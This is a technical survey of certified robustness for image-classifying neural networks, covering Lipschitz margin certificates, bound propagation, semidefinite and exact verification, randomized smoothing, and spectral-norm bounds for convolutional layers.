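# Certified robustness of neural networks using input distributions and convolutional structure

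## What a certificate guarantees, and what convolutions and data add

Certified robustness is the area of machine learning concerned with proving, rather than testing, that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's prediction. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which compute a score for each class from a picture's pixel values and predict the class with the highest score. A proof for one input and one size of change is called a certificate. General methods for producing certificates make little use of a network's convolutional structure or the source of its inputs, though people often know both. Using either can produce certificates that cover larger changes or take less computation. Using knowledge of the inputs can also produce a weaker guarantee that is still called a certificate, so the term needs a careful definition.

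Proof is needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered very slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found one for every image they tried on every network they studied, by using an optimiser to search for a tiny change that would flip the prediction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that the network often gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

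Convolution alone does not protect a network against adversarial perturbations. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single step of gradient descent flips the prediction of a two-class convolutional network with random weights with probability at least 0.95. When most pixel values are well away from zero, the step has a length of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the image as a vector and d is the number of values in it. For a 224-by-224 colour image, d = 150,528 and √d ≈ 388, so a change of about a quarter of one per cent of the image's length is enough, up to constants that depend on the architecture. The proof requires random weights, smooth activations and a fixed depth, and does not directly carry over to trained networks.

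A failed attack is weak evidence that a network is robust, because a better attack may succeed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, describes a decade in which stronger or merely better-tuned attacks broke defences that had withstood earlier ones. A certificate guarantees that no attack of a stated size can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

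### Perturbation sets, soundness and certified accuracy

The network predicts class f(x) on input x, and δ is a change to x. The perturbation set contains every δ that the attacker may use. The two most common perturbation sets are the Euclidean ball, which contains every δ whose length ‖δ‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most r, and the maximum-change ball, which contains every δ that changes no single value by more than ε. The Euclidean ball lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels, while the maximum-change ball lets the attacker change every pixel, but each only slightly. The radii r and ε are not directly comparable, because changing all d values by ε gives a Euclidean length of ε√d. On a 28-by-28 grey image, where √d = √784 = 28, a Euclidean certificate needs a radius of at least 0.28 to cover a maximum change of 0.01.

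A certificate at radius r is a proof that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in the ball of radius r. The certified radius is the largest r for which a given method produces such a proof, and it may be much smaller than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

For both balls, a certificate is still useful when the clean image is unavailable and the received image may already carry an attack. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explains why. If the clean image lies within r of the received one, a certificate of radius r at the received image also covers the clean image, so the two must share a prediction.

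A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input whose classification an attacker can change. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every robust input. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, equates soundness with no false positives and completeness with no false negatives. A certificate requires soundness, but practitioners often give up completeness because complete verification is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units (units that output the larger of zero and their input), which makes it impractical for large networks. When an incomplete method does not certify an input, the input may be fragile or the method may be too loose to prove it robust.

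Brau and colleagues stress that a certified prediction is stable but may be wrong. If a network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a certificate at that image proves that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy accounts for correctness by using a labelled test set. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies at a stated radius. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and a method certifies 700 images, 620 of which are among the 800. The certified accuracy is 62%, so the true share of predictions that are both correct and robust is at least 62%. Attacks give an upper bound: if the best available attack changes the prediction for 130 of the 800, the true share is at most 67%.

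### The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant

The simplest certificate needs two numbers. One is the margin M, the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up, which anyone can read off after running the network once. The other is a number L such that the vector of scores F satisfies

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for every x and every δ.

The smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can amplify a change. Any larger L also satisfies the inequality, so an upper bound will do. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that no change shorter than

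r = M / (√2 · L)

can alter the prediction.

To prove this, let y be the predicted class and j any rival, and let a and b be the changes in their scores. The lead of y over j starts at M or more and changes by a − b. The inequality above limits the whole vector of score changes, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The lead therefore shrinks most when the score of y falls by L‖δ‖/√2 and the score of j rises by the same amount, for a total loss of √2 · L‖δ‖. If that loss is less than M, y stays ahead of every rival.

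With a margin of 2.0 and L = 1, the certified radius is 2.0/1.414, or 1.41. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that covers turning any single value from black to white. With L = 100 the radius is 0.014, which covers changing a single value by fewer than 4 grey levels out of 255. The formula gives 0.014 whether the network actually amplifies some changes a hundredfold or 100 is just the best bound anyone could compute. If the true constant is 1, the network is as robust as in the first case, but the proof certifies only one per cent of that radius.

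Bounds on L can easily be far worse than 100. A quick way to get one is to multiply the constants of the layers. Szegedy and colleagues published per-layer bounds for AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. The eight figures, each between 2.75 and 11, multiply to about 790,000, so a margin of 2.0 would certify a radius of less than two millionths. They noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist.

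Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the loss arises. On a small network with ordinary training, the median length of the attacks they found was 0.97 and the median certified radius was 0.012, about 80 times less. They estimate that their computed L differed from the network's actual Lipschitz constant by a factor of 39.9. Using the local constant, which counts only changes near the given input, would have gained a further factor of only 1.13, leaving a factor of 1.82. These estimates come from sampled gradients, so the split is rough, but the loss comes mostly from the computed bound. When they trained the same network to keep its margin large relative to L, the median certified radius rose to 1.02. The proof was the same, so that gain came largely from changing the network.

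A large margin guarantees little robustness unless L is also small. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one small photograph for two networks. The margin of ResNet-56, a standard network, is 10.2 at the photograph but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

### What convolutional structure adds

In a fully connected layer every unit takes a weighted sum of all the inputs. A convolutional layer is more restricted. Its connections are local, so the unit at position p sums only over a small window around p, often 3 by 3 positions. All positions also share one set of weights, so the layer repeats the same computation across the whole image. In symbols, and leaving out a scaling factor that Daniely and Mehalel include,

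z(p) = W₁x(p + o₁) + W₂x(p + o₂) + … + Wₙx(p + oₙ),

where the o's are the fixed offsets within the window (nine of them for a 3-by-3 window) and each W is a small matrix that mixes the channels, such as red, green and blue. The saving is large. From a 32-by-32 grey image to an output of the same size, a fully connected layer has 1,024 × 1,024 weights, about a million. A 3-by-3 convolution has nine.

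The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input that can affect it. For a first-layer unit, this is the 3-by-3-pixel window. A second-layer unit depends on a 3-by-3 block of first-layer units. With a stride of 1, meaning that the window moves one position at a time, the outer units in this block extend the field one pixel beyond the middle unit's window on every side, making it 5 by 5 pixels. Each further 3-by-3 layer adds another pixel on every side, so the field is 2n + 1 pixels wide after n layers, or 21 by 21 after ten. Larger strides widen it faster. If the first layer has a stride of 2, a second-layer unit already has a 7-by-7 field.

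Locality and weight sharing are properties of the network that hold for any input, so a proof that relies on them gives a guarantee at least as strong as one that ignores them. With 3-by-3 filters, a second-layer unit in a 32-by-32 image depends on only 25 of the 1,024 pixels. Bound propagation, which carries upper and lower limits on unit values through the layers, can ignore the other 999 for that unit. Changing one corner of the image cannot affect a unit whose receptive field lies elsewhere. Because the weights repeat, the same description of a layer applies at every position. Locality helps less with depth, because after sixteen such layers the receptive field is 33 pixels wide, wider than the image.

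### Three ways of using data

Robustness papers that use data may rely on facts about the network near one actual input, a known distribution of noise on one input, or the distribution from which all the inputs come. The terms for these approaches overlap, but the guarantees differ. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) compare six definitions of robustness and remark that the field has never agreed on which one truly represents robustness.

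**Facts near one input.** The margin formula still works if L holds only within distance R of the input, provided the certified radius does not exceed R. With a margin of 2.0 and a local L of 4 that holds out to R = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.35. This guarantee is pointwise and deterministic. It covers this particular input, even against an attacker who knows everything about the network and picks the worst δ in the ball.

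The possible gain is large, but estimates can be mistaken for bounds. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) computed a Lipschitz constant of 2,510 for the convolutional part of a trained AlexNet. The largest local constant they estimated at 500 photographs was 1.44, some 1,700 times smaller. These local estimates describe how steep the network is only at the photographs themselves, while a certificate needs an upper bound over the whole ball around each one, which is harder to get. They also measured the ratio of output distance to input distance for a million random pairs of photographs, and the largest was 0.0073. This ratio describes typical pictures and gives no protection against an attacker, who does not move from one photograph to another.

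**A noise distribution on one input.** When the disturbance to an input is random with a known distribution, as with sensor noise or rounding, a certificate can bound the probability that the prediction stays the same. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bounds the margin from below by a linear function of the input, then computes the probability that this function stays positive under the noise. With an accepted failure probability of 0.01%, it certified noise levels up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case method did on small networks, and up to 32.8% larger on large ones. This weaker guarantee is reasonable for sensor noise but not for an attacker, who needs only one δ that works and will not pick it at random.

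Small adversarial changes can reduce a network's accuracy more than much larger random noise. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet 51% of the predictions stayed correct. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 on the same scale made every prediction wrong.

When Weng and colleagues write that the input "follows some given distribution", they mean a distribution of noise with its mean at one image, not a population of images. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025), the noise distribution may vary with the input, but it still describes noise on one input. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes a local measure, which averages over the noise at a fixed input x, from a global measure, which averages the local measure over inputs x from the population.

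Zhao also warns against sorting methods by whether they use random numbers. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it, yet still certifies a radius against the worst case. This guarantee is pointwise, although it can be wrong with some small probability, such as 0.1%, because of the method's own sampling.

A marginal guarantee holds on average over the input distribution. In the version that Zargarbashi and colleagues define, a method approves or rejects each input, and the probability that it approves an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped is at most α. The attacker may still choose any δ in the ball. The guarantee averages over clean images, so its weakness differs from that of a noise guarantee, which averages over the δ's. With α = 0.05, one should expect at most 500 such failures in 10,000 inputs, but they could include every input from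 a class that makes up 5% of the population. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold for any particular input, class or subpopulation.

A certified accuracy of 62% means that 62% of the images each have their own proof, whereas a marginal guarantee provides no proof for any individual approved image. The two are easy to confuse because both are averages over a population.

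The input distribution can also affect the network during training, before any proof. Tsuzuku and colleagues train the network on a sample of images, then certify with a formula that doesn't depend on the input distribution. If the images in deployment look nothing like the training set, fewer of them may get a useful radius, but each radius that the formula gives still holds.

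## Compute the baseline: general methods and what they cost

Convolutional structure and data are worth using only if they improve on what a general method certifies. General methods use the network's weights and the perturbation set, except for randomized smoothing, which only needs to run the network many times. The methods differ mainly in how tightly they bound the network's scores and how quickly the computation grows with the network's size.

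A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show the differences:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂,  y₂ = x₁ − x₂,  output = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂).

Each input may take any value from −1 to 1, which is a maximum-change ball of size ε = 1 around (0, 0). Suppose the output is a rival class's score and the predicted class has a fixed score of 2.5. The output never exceeds 2. When both units are active, their sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is active, the output equals y₁ or y₂, which are also at most 2. The prediction is therefore robust, but a method that uses upper bounds can certify it only if it proves that the output is bounded by a number below 2.5.

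### Interval propagation

Interval propagation computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every unit, one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, the upper limit combines the positive weights with the upper limits of the previous layer and the negative weights with its lower limits:

u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,  l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b.

Here W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights, and b holds the constants the layer adds. A ReLU replaces any negative limit with zero.

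In the example, y₁ and y₂ both range over [−2, 2], so each ReLU outputs a value in [0, 2] and the upper bound on their sum is 4. That bound is too loose for a certificate. The two units can't both reach 2, because y₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Interval bounds miss this dependence because they treat each unit separately.

The method is sound but incomplete, and it takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants takes even less, because it only has to be done once for all inputs.

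The looseness of interval bounds compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this while splitting a verifier's work between two GPUs. To reduce communication between the GPUs, they replaced tighter bounds with intervals at some hidden units. On digit classifiers with 256 units per layer, this changed the output bounds by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six.

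### Linear relaxation: Fast-Lin and CROWN

Linear relaxation keeps the link to the inputs by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Only some units need this. If a unit's lower limit is at least zero, its ReLU passes the value on unchanged, and if its upper limit is at most zero, the ReLU outputs zero. The remaining units, with l < 0 < u, are undecided. For these the line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph is an upper bound:

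ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so each ReLU is at most y/2 + 1. The output is then at most (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2. The x₂ terms cancel in this sum, which they could not do with interval bounds, leaving x₁ + 2. This is at most 3, which is still above 2.5, so there is no certificate yet.

In a deeper network the calculation runs backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient and whether the bound on the output is upper or lower. It then substitutes the formula for the previous layer and repeats until only a linear function a·x + c of the inputs remains. The minimum of that function over the perturbation set is its value at the clean input minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients for a maximum-change ball, or minus r times the Euclidean length of a for a Euclidean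 ball. The lines depend on l and u, so the method must first run the same backward calculation for the hidden layers.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach as Fast-Lin. Its lower line is parallel to the upper one and passes through the origin. On small networks, its certified radius was a third to a half of the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, an exact solver of the time. On larger networks, its radii were within 35% of those from linear programming, and usually within about 10%.

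The lower line need not be parallel to the upper one, because any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. The choice of slope can change the bound a good deal. In the example, Fast-Lin's slope of ½ gives the output a lower bound of x₁, which can be as low as −1, while plain intervals gave 0. A slope of 0 also gives 0, which is the true minimum. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the slope vary from unit to unit and certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. CROWN also handles smooth activations such as the sigmoid. In 2018 it could certify an input to a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

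A later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. Every slope it tries gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early gives a looser bound but still a valid one.

### Linear programming and the convex relaxation barrier

Fast-Lin and CROWN use one lower line per ReLU. Linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, can use both lower edges at once:

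z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

where z stands for the ReLU's output. These constraints describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. No convex relaxation that treats the unit on its own can be tighter.

Even this relaxation gives 3 on the example. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, y₁ and y₂ both equal 1, and the triangle allows each z to be 1.5, although the true ReLU output is 1. The excess comes from the shape of the triangle, so a better solver can't remove it.

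Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this limit applies to a family of methods. They put Fast-Lin, CROWN and several others into one framework, in which each method relaxes one layer's nonlinearity at a time, and proved that none of them can give a tighter bound than the best relaxation in the framework. The same limit applies to methods that work on the dual problem, which looks for the best provable bound directly.

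Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to measure how far existing methods fell short of the limit. They solved the best relaxation exactly for networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The certified radii were only slightly larger than those of an existing fast method. The smallest successful attacks were consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radii. Some of that gap may be due to attacks that missed the nearest adversarial example, but a gap also remained where the researchers could compare the best relaxation with exact answers.

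In practice, a better single-unit relaxation is unlikely to help much. The barrier does not apply to constraints that tie several units together or to methods that split the problem into cases. It also does not mean that every network has a large gap, since developers can train a network so that its relaxations are tight.

### Semidefinite relaxation

Semidefinite relaxation relates units to one another through products of their values. A ReLU with input y and output z satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0, and the last condition forces z to be either 0 or y. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable and arranges these new variables in a matrix. It then requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that always holds when the entries are products of actual numbers.

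For the example one can do the calculation by hand. Adding the product conditions for the two units and completing the squares gives

(z₁ + z₂ − x₁)² + (z₁ − z₂ − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.

The first square is therefore at most 2, so z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 2.41. The semidefinite relaxation attains exactly this value. Since 2.41 is below 2.5, the semidefinite relaxation certifies the prediction, which no single-unit relaxation could do.

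The remaining gap between 2.41 and 2 arises partly because the relaxation allows impossible values for some products. Neither 1 + x₂ nor z₁ − y₁ can be negative, yet at the relaxation's optimum the value that stands for their product is −0.29. A doubly non-negative relaxation prevents this by writing all the quantities as non-negative variables and requiring the value that stands for each product of two of them to be non-negative.

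Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, reduced the computation needed to solve this tighter relaxation. They write the N-row matrix as the product of an N-by-2 matrix and its transpose, which cuts the number of unknowns from about N² to 2N. The problem is then no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum. The relaxation's true minimum is a safe lower bound on the margin, but a local minimum may lie above the margin that an attacker can reach, so using it for certification would be unsound.

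They therefore added a test that proves a solution is globally optimal, and it gave no false positives. The method found the exact answer 95% of the time on 100 networks with random weights, two inputs and ten hidden units. On wider and deeper variants of these networks, it found the relaxation's global optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture. But the optimality test requires solving a semidefinite problem as large as the original, so the complete procedure does not scale yet. All the networks in the accuracy tests were small and untrained, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays this tight on large trained networks.

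### Exact search and branch and bound

Exact methods are complete, so they eventually find an adversarial example if an input is not robust. The problem they solve is NP-complete because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula. The SAT ReLU benchmark, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), does this explicitly. Each input ranges from 0 to 1 and stands for a true-or-false variable. Half the network computes whether the formula is true, and the other half produces a positive output if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. The network can reach a certain output if and only if the formula has a solution. A method that was fast on all networks would therefore be fast on all such formulas, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

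Approximating the radius is also hard in general. For attacks measured by the sum of the absolute changes, Weng and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one unless P = NP. Here n is the number of units, so the factor is about 9.2 for a network with 10,000 units. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be much easier.

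Early exact verifiers handled only tiny networks. Reluplex, published in 2017, extended a satisfiability solver with rules for ReLUs and took several hours on a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Mixed-integer programming expresses the same search with a switch s, equal to 0 or 1, for each undecided unit:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z ≤ us,  z ≤ y − l(1 − s).

With s = 1 the constraints force z = y, and with s = 0 they force z = 0. A network with k undecided units has up to 2ᵏ settings of the switches. Units already decided by the bounds need no switch, so tighter bounds shorten the search. Salman and colleagues note that mixed-integer verification was fast on networks trained with a relaxation in mind and much slower on normally trained ones.

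Branch and bound combines the search with the bounds that are quick to compute. When the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem, for example into y₁ < 0 and y₁ ≥ 0, and bounds each part. In the running example, the part with y₁ < 0 has z₁ = 0, and the linear bound on z₂ gives an output of at most 2. The part with y₁ ≥ 0 has z₁ = y₁, but its bound is still 3. Splitting that part by the sign of y₂ makes the output either 2x₁ or y₁, both at most 2, so two splits lower the overall bound from 3 to the exact answer, 2.

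The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, works this way, starting with α-CROWN and splitting only if that fails. In a branch where y ≥ 0, an upper bound stays valid if a non-negative multiple β of y is added to it, so the verifier can choose β to make the final bound as tight as possible. This replaces the linear program that older verifiers solved for each branch. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, explains that the verifier can also split the input box and process tens of thousands of the smaller boxes at once on a GPU. The current version adds cutting planes, constraints learned during the search that rule out combinations of unit states. For small networks it can call a mixed-integer solver instead.

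### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP runs verifiers from different teams on the same problems and on machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. In the 2026 edition, α,β-CROWN came first in both tracks. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second and solved 3,108.

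The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for this network, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per property. The properties ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The result therefore shows that exact verifiers can handle a network of this size, but not that VGG-16 is robust to changes of a useful size.

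Smaller networks can be harder to verify. With 100 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 properties on two CIFAR-100 residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, found counterexamples to 33 and left 40 unsolved. The benchmark excluded images that plain CROWN could certify. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that ran an attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, found the same number of counterexamples but proved none. All the proofs on these problems therefore came from what α,β-CROWN adds to plain bound propagation.

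Ladner and colleagues also give results for networks trained to be certifiable, which are more relevant to anyone who controls the training. Exact verification has become a bottleneck even for these networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 cases across six convolutional networks.

Timeouts can make it impossible to rank two networks. On CIFAR-10 with a maximum change of 2/255, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.0% and timeouts on 6.6% of the images. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.3% and timeouts on 14.3%. If every timeout were a robust, correctly classified image, the true figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

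A sound method can also have an unsound implementation. The organisers counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts are incomplete, because the scoring penalises a false proof only when some tool produces a counterexample. On two small vision transformers, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, while another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that it may not reveal soundness errors.

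### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing relies on a majority vote, so nobody has to analyse the base network that classifies each noisy copy. The noise is usually Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every input value. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the top class. If p is greater than ½, the smoothed classifier's prediction is constant within the Euclidean radius

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

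where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With p = 0.841 the radius is σ, and with p = 0.977 it is 2σ.

The formula comes from considering the worst possible base network. An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof assumes only that the base network gives the top class to a share p of the original cloud. In the worst case, these are the copies with the lowest ratio of density after the shift to density before it. For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far a copy lies along the direction of δ, and it rises in that direction. The worst base network therefore gives the top class to every copy on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

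For a share p of the original cloud to fall on the near side, the boundary must lie at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by ‖δ‖, so the top class's probability falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This probability stays above ½ until ‖δ‖ reaches σ · Φ⁻¹(p), when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. A base network can have such a flat boundary, so no argument that uses only p can give a larger radius.

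In practice p is unknown, so the certifier estimates it from samples and, to stay safe, uses a lower confidence limit instead of the observed share. This caps the radius even when every sample agrees. If the true probability is p, then n samples all get the top class with probability pⁿ. An allowed error of 0.001 therefore gives a lower limit of 0.001^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for n = 100,000. The largest radius any input can get from that many samples is about 3.8σ. Using a million samples, ten times as many, would raise this cap by only 14%, to about 4.35σ.

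More noise raises the cap but makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p. Most work uses the same σ for all inputs, though the noise can be chosen for each one. With σ = 0.5, the cap is 1.9. On a 224-by-224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 1.9 covers changing every value by up to 0.005, or a little over one grey level out of 255.

The sampling is slow. According to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026), the 2019 work that established the radius formula took about 110 seconds per photograph to process 100,000 samples on a 2018 graphics card. At that rate, 50,000 photographs would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. *RRISE* replaces the sampling with one run of a second network trained to predict the vote, but its guarantee is an average over inputs from the test distribution.

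The usual pointwise certificate is incomplete, since a smoothed classifier may be robust well beyond the radius certified from p. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a system that relies on it must predict by majority vote rather than from a single run of the base network.

### How cost grows with network size

For a fully connected network with m layers of n units, one forward pass takes about mn² multiplications. The table compares the methods' computation with this baseline. Its memory figures exclude the weights.

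| Method | Bound in the example | Time | Memory | Guarantee | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 4 | mn² | n | Sound, incomplete | Any network that one can run, but the bounds loosen with depth |
| Fast-Lin, CROWN | 3 | m²n³ | n² or more | Sound, incomplete | A test network with 1.1 billion weights, on one GPU |
| Linear programming | 3 | Polynomial, with up to two programs per unit | Grows with the number of weights | Sound, incomplete | Digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, at great expense |
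| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41 | (mn)³ per solver step | (mn)² | Sound, incomplete | About a hundred hidden units for a direct doubly non-negative solution |
| Branch and bound | 2 | Exponential in the undecided units, at worst | Grows with the branches processed together | Sound, complete | VGG-16, with 138 million parameters |
| Randomized smoothing | Does not apply | mn² times the number of samples | As for running the network | Sound up to a chosen error probability, incomplete | Any network that one can run 100,000 times per input |

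Linear relaxation has an n³ term because it must bound all n units of a layer. It carries an n-by-n table of coefficients back through every earlier layer, multiplying two n-by-n matrices at each step. The total is about m²n³/2, equivalent to mn/2 ordinary runs of the network. For six layers of 256 units, that is 768 runs, which a GPU can do largely in parallel. Most of the coefficients in a convolutional layer are zero, and CNN-Cert, a version of this method for convolutional networks, skips them.

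Semidefinite relaxation uses a matrix with a row for every unit in the network, so doubling the number of units multiplies the memory by four and the time per solver step by eight. Zhang and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to solve the doubly non-negative relaxation directly for a network with eleven hidden layers of eleven units.

Linear relaxation also often runs out of memory before it runs out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of 3.8 gigabytes for CROWN on a network with four layers of 4,096 units. Doubling the width raised the peak to 14.8 gigabytes, and doubling the depth instead raised it to 16.7. Splitting the weights evenly between two GPUs cut the peak on each by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds.

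That saving disappears once branch and bound begins, because the verifier must store a separate set of slopes for every branch. When α,β-CROWN processed 4,096 branches at a time on a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes.

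## Bound how much a convolutional layer can amplify a change

The certified radius M/(√2 · L) requires an upper bound on L, which is usually computed layer by layer. For a linear layer, L is the spectral norm, the most the layer's matrix can stretch a vector by. Convolutional layers are linear, but their matrices are enormous. In *Fantastic Four*, Singla and Feizi (2019) give the example of 64 filters of 7 by 7 applied to a 224-by-224 colour image. The filters have 9,408 weights, but the matrix has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns, or about 121 billion entries. Nearly all the entries are zero and the rest repeat the same few weights, so the weights alone are enough to bound the norm.

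A one-dimensional layer with the kernel (1, 2, 1) shows how the methods differ:

z(p) = x(p − 1) + 2x(p) + x(p + 1).

The signal is circular, so the last value is next to the first. A constant signal comes out four times as large, so the norm is at least 4.

### Counting how often each input is reused

Tsuzuku and colleagues treat a convolution as one small matrix W′ applied to every window of the input. W′ has a row for each output channel and a column for each weight in a filter. The squared length of the output is the sum of ‖W′v‖² over all windows v, which is at most ‖W′‖² times the sum of ‖v‖². If no input value appears in more than m windows, the sum of ‖v‖² is at most m‖x‖². The norm of the layer therefore satisfies

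‖W′‖ ≤ norm ≤ √m · ‖W′‖.

For the filter (1, 2, 1), ‖W′‖ = √6 ≈ 2.45 and each value appears in three windows, so the upper bound is √18 ≈ 4.24. The bound exceeds 4 because it is reached only if every window is a multiple of (1, 2, 1), which is impossible when the windows overlap.

A common shortcut in training is to use ‖W′‖ itself as the layer's norm. This is only a lower bound on the norm, so it is unsafe for certification. In the example it is too small by a factor of 1.63, and over ten such layers the error would grow to a factor of about 135.

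### The Fourier transform for circular padding

A circular convolution turns a wave into a wave of the same frequency. The kernel (1, 2, 1) multiplies a wave of frequency ω by 2 + 2cos ω, which peaks at 4 when ω = 0. Every signal is a sum of such orthogonal waves, so no signal can grow by more than the most amplified wave, and the convolution's norm is exactly 4.

With c input and c output channels, each frequency has a c-by-c matrix instead of a single multiplier. An n-by-n image has n² frequencies, and the layer's norm is the largest norm among these matrices.

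A full singular value decomposition of the original matrix, which has n²c rows, takes time of order n⁶c³. The Fourier method takes about n²c³ for the n² small decompositions, plus c²n² log n for the transform. This makes it roughly n⁴ times faster, or about a million times for a 32-by-32 image. With 64 channels, it also cuts the stored entries from 4.3 billion to 4.2 million.

Power iteration takes even less computation if only the largest singular value matters. It repeatedly applies a matrix and its transpose to a random vector, turning the vector towards the direction the matrix stretches most. But Brau and colleagues warn that the estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes the radius too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term that makes the bound valid with high probability.

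*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) uses Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm, the largest singular value, from above. Each step replaces a matrix W by WᵀW, which squares the singular values and makes the largest one more dominant. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never smaller than its largest singular value. Computing this quantity after any number of steps and then undoing the repeated squaring therefore gives a valid upper bound on the original norm.

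### Cheap bounds from reshaped kernels

Singla and Feizi arrange the weights of an h-by-w kernel into four different matrices, take the smallest of the four spectral norms and multiply it by √(hw). This avoids the n² frequencies, so the amount of computation does not depend on the size of the image. One of the four matrices is W′, and at stride 1 the bound from W′ matches the reuse-count bound on any image that is not very small. The other three matrices sometimes give a tighter bound.

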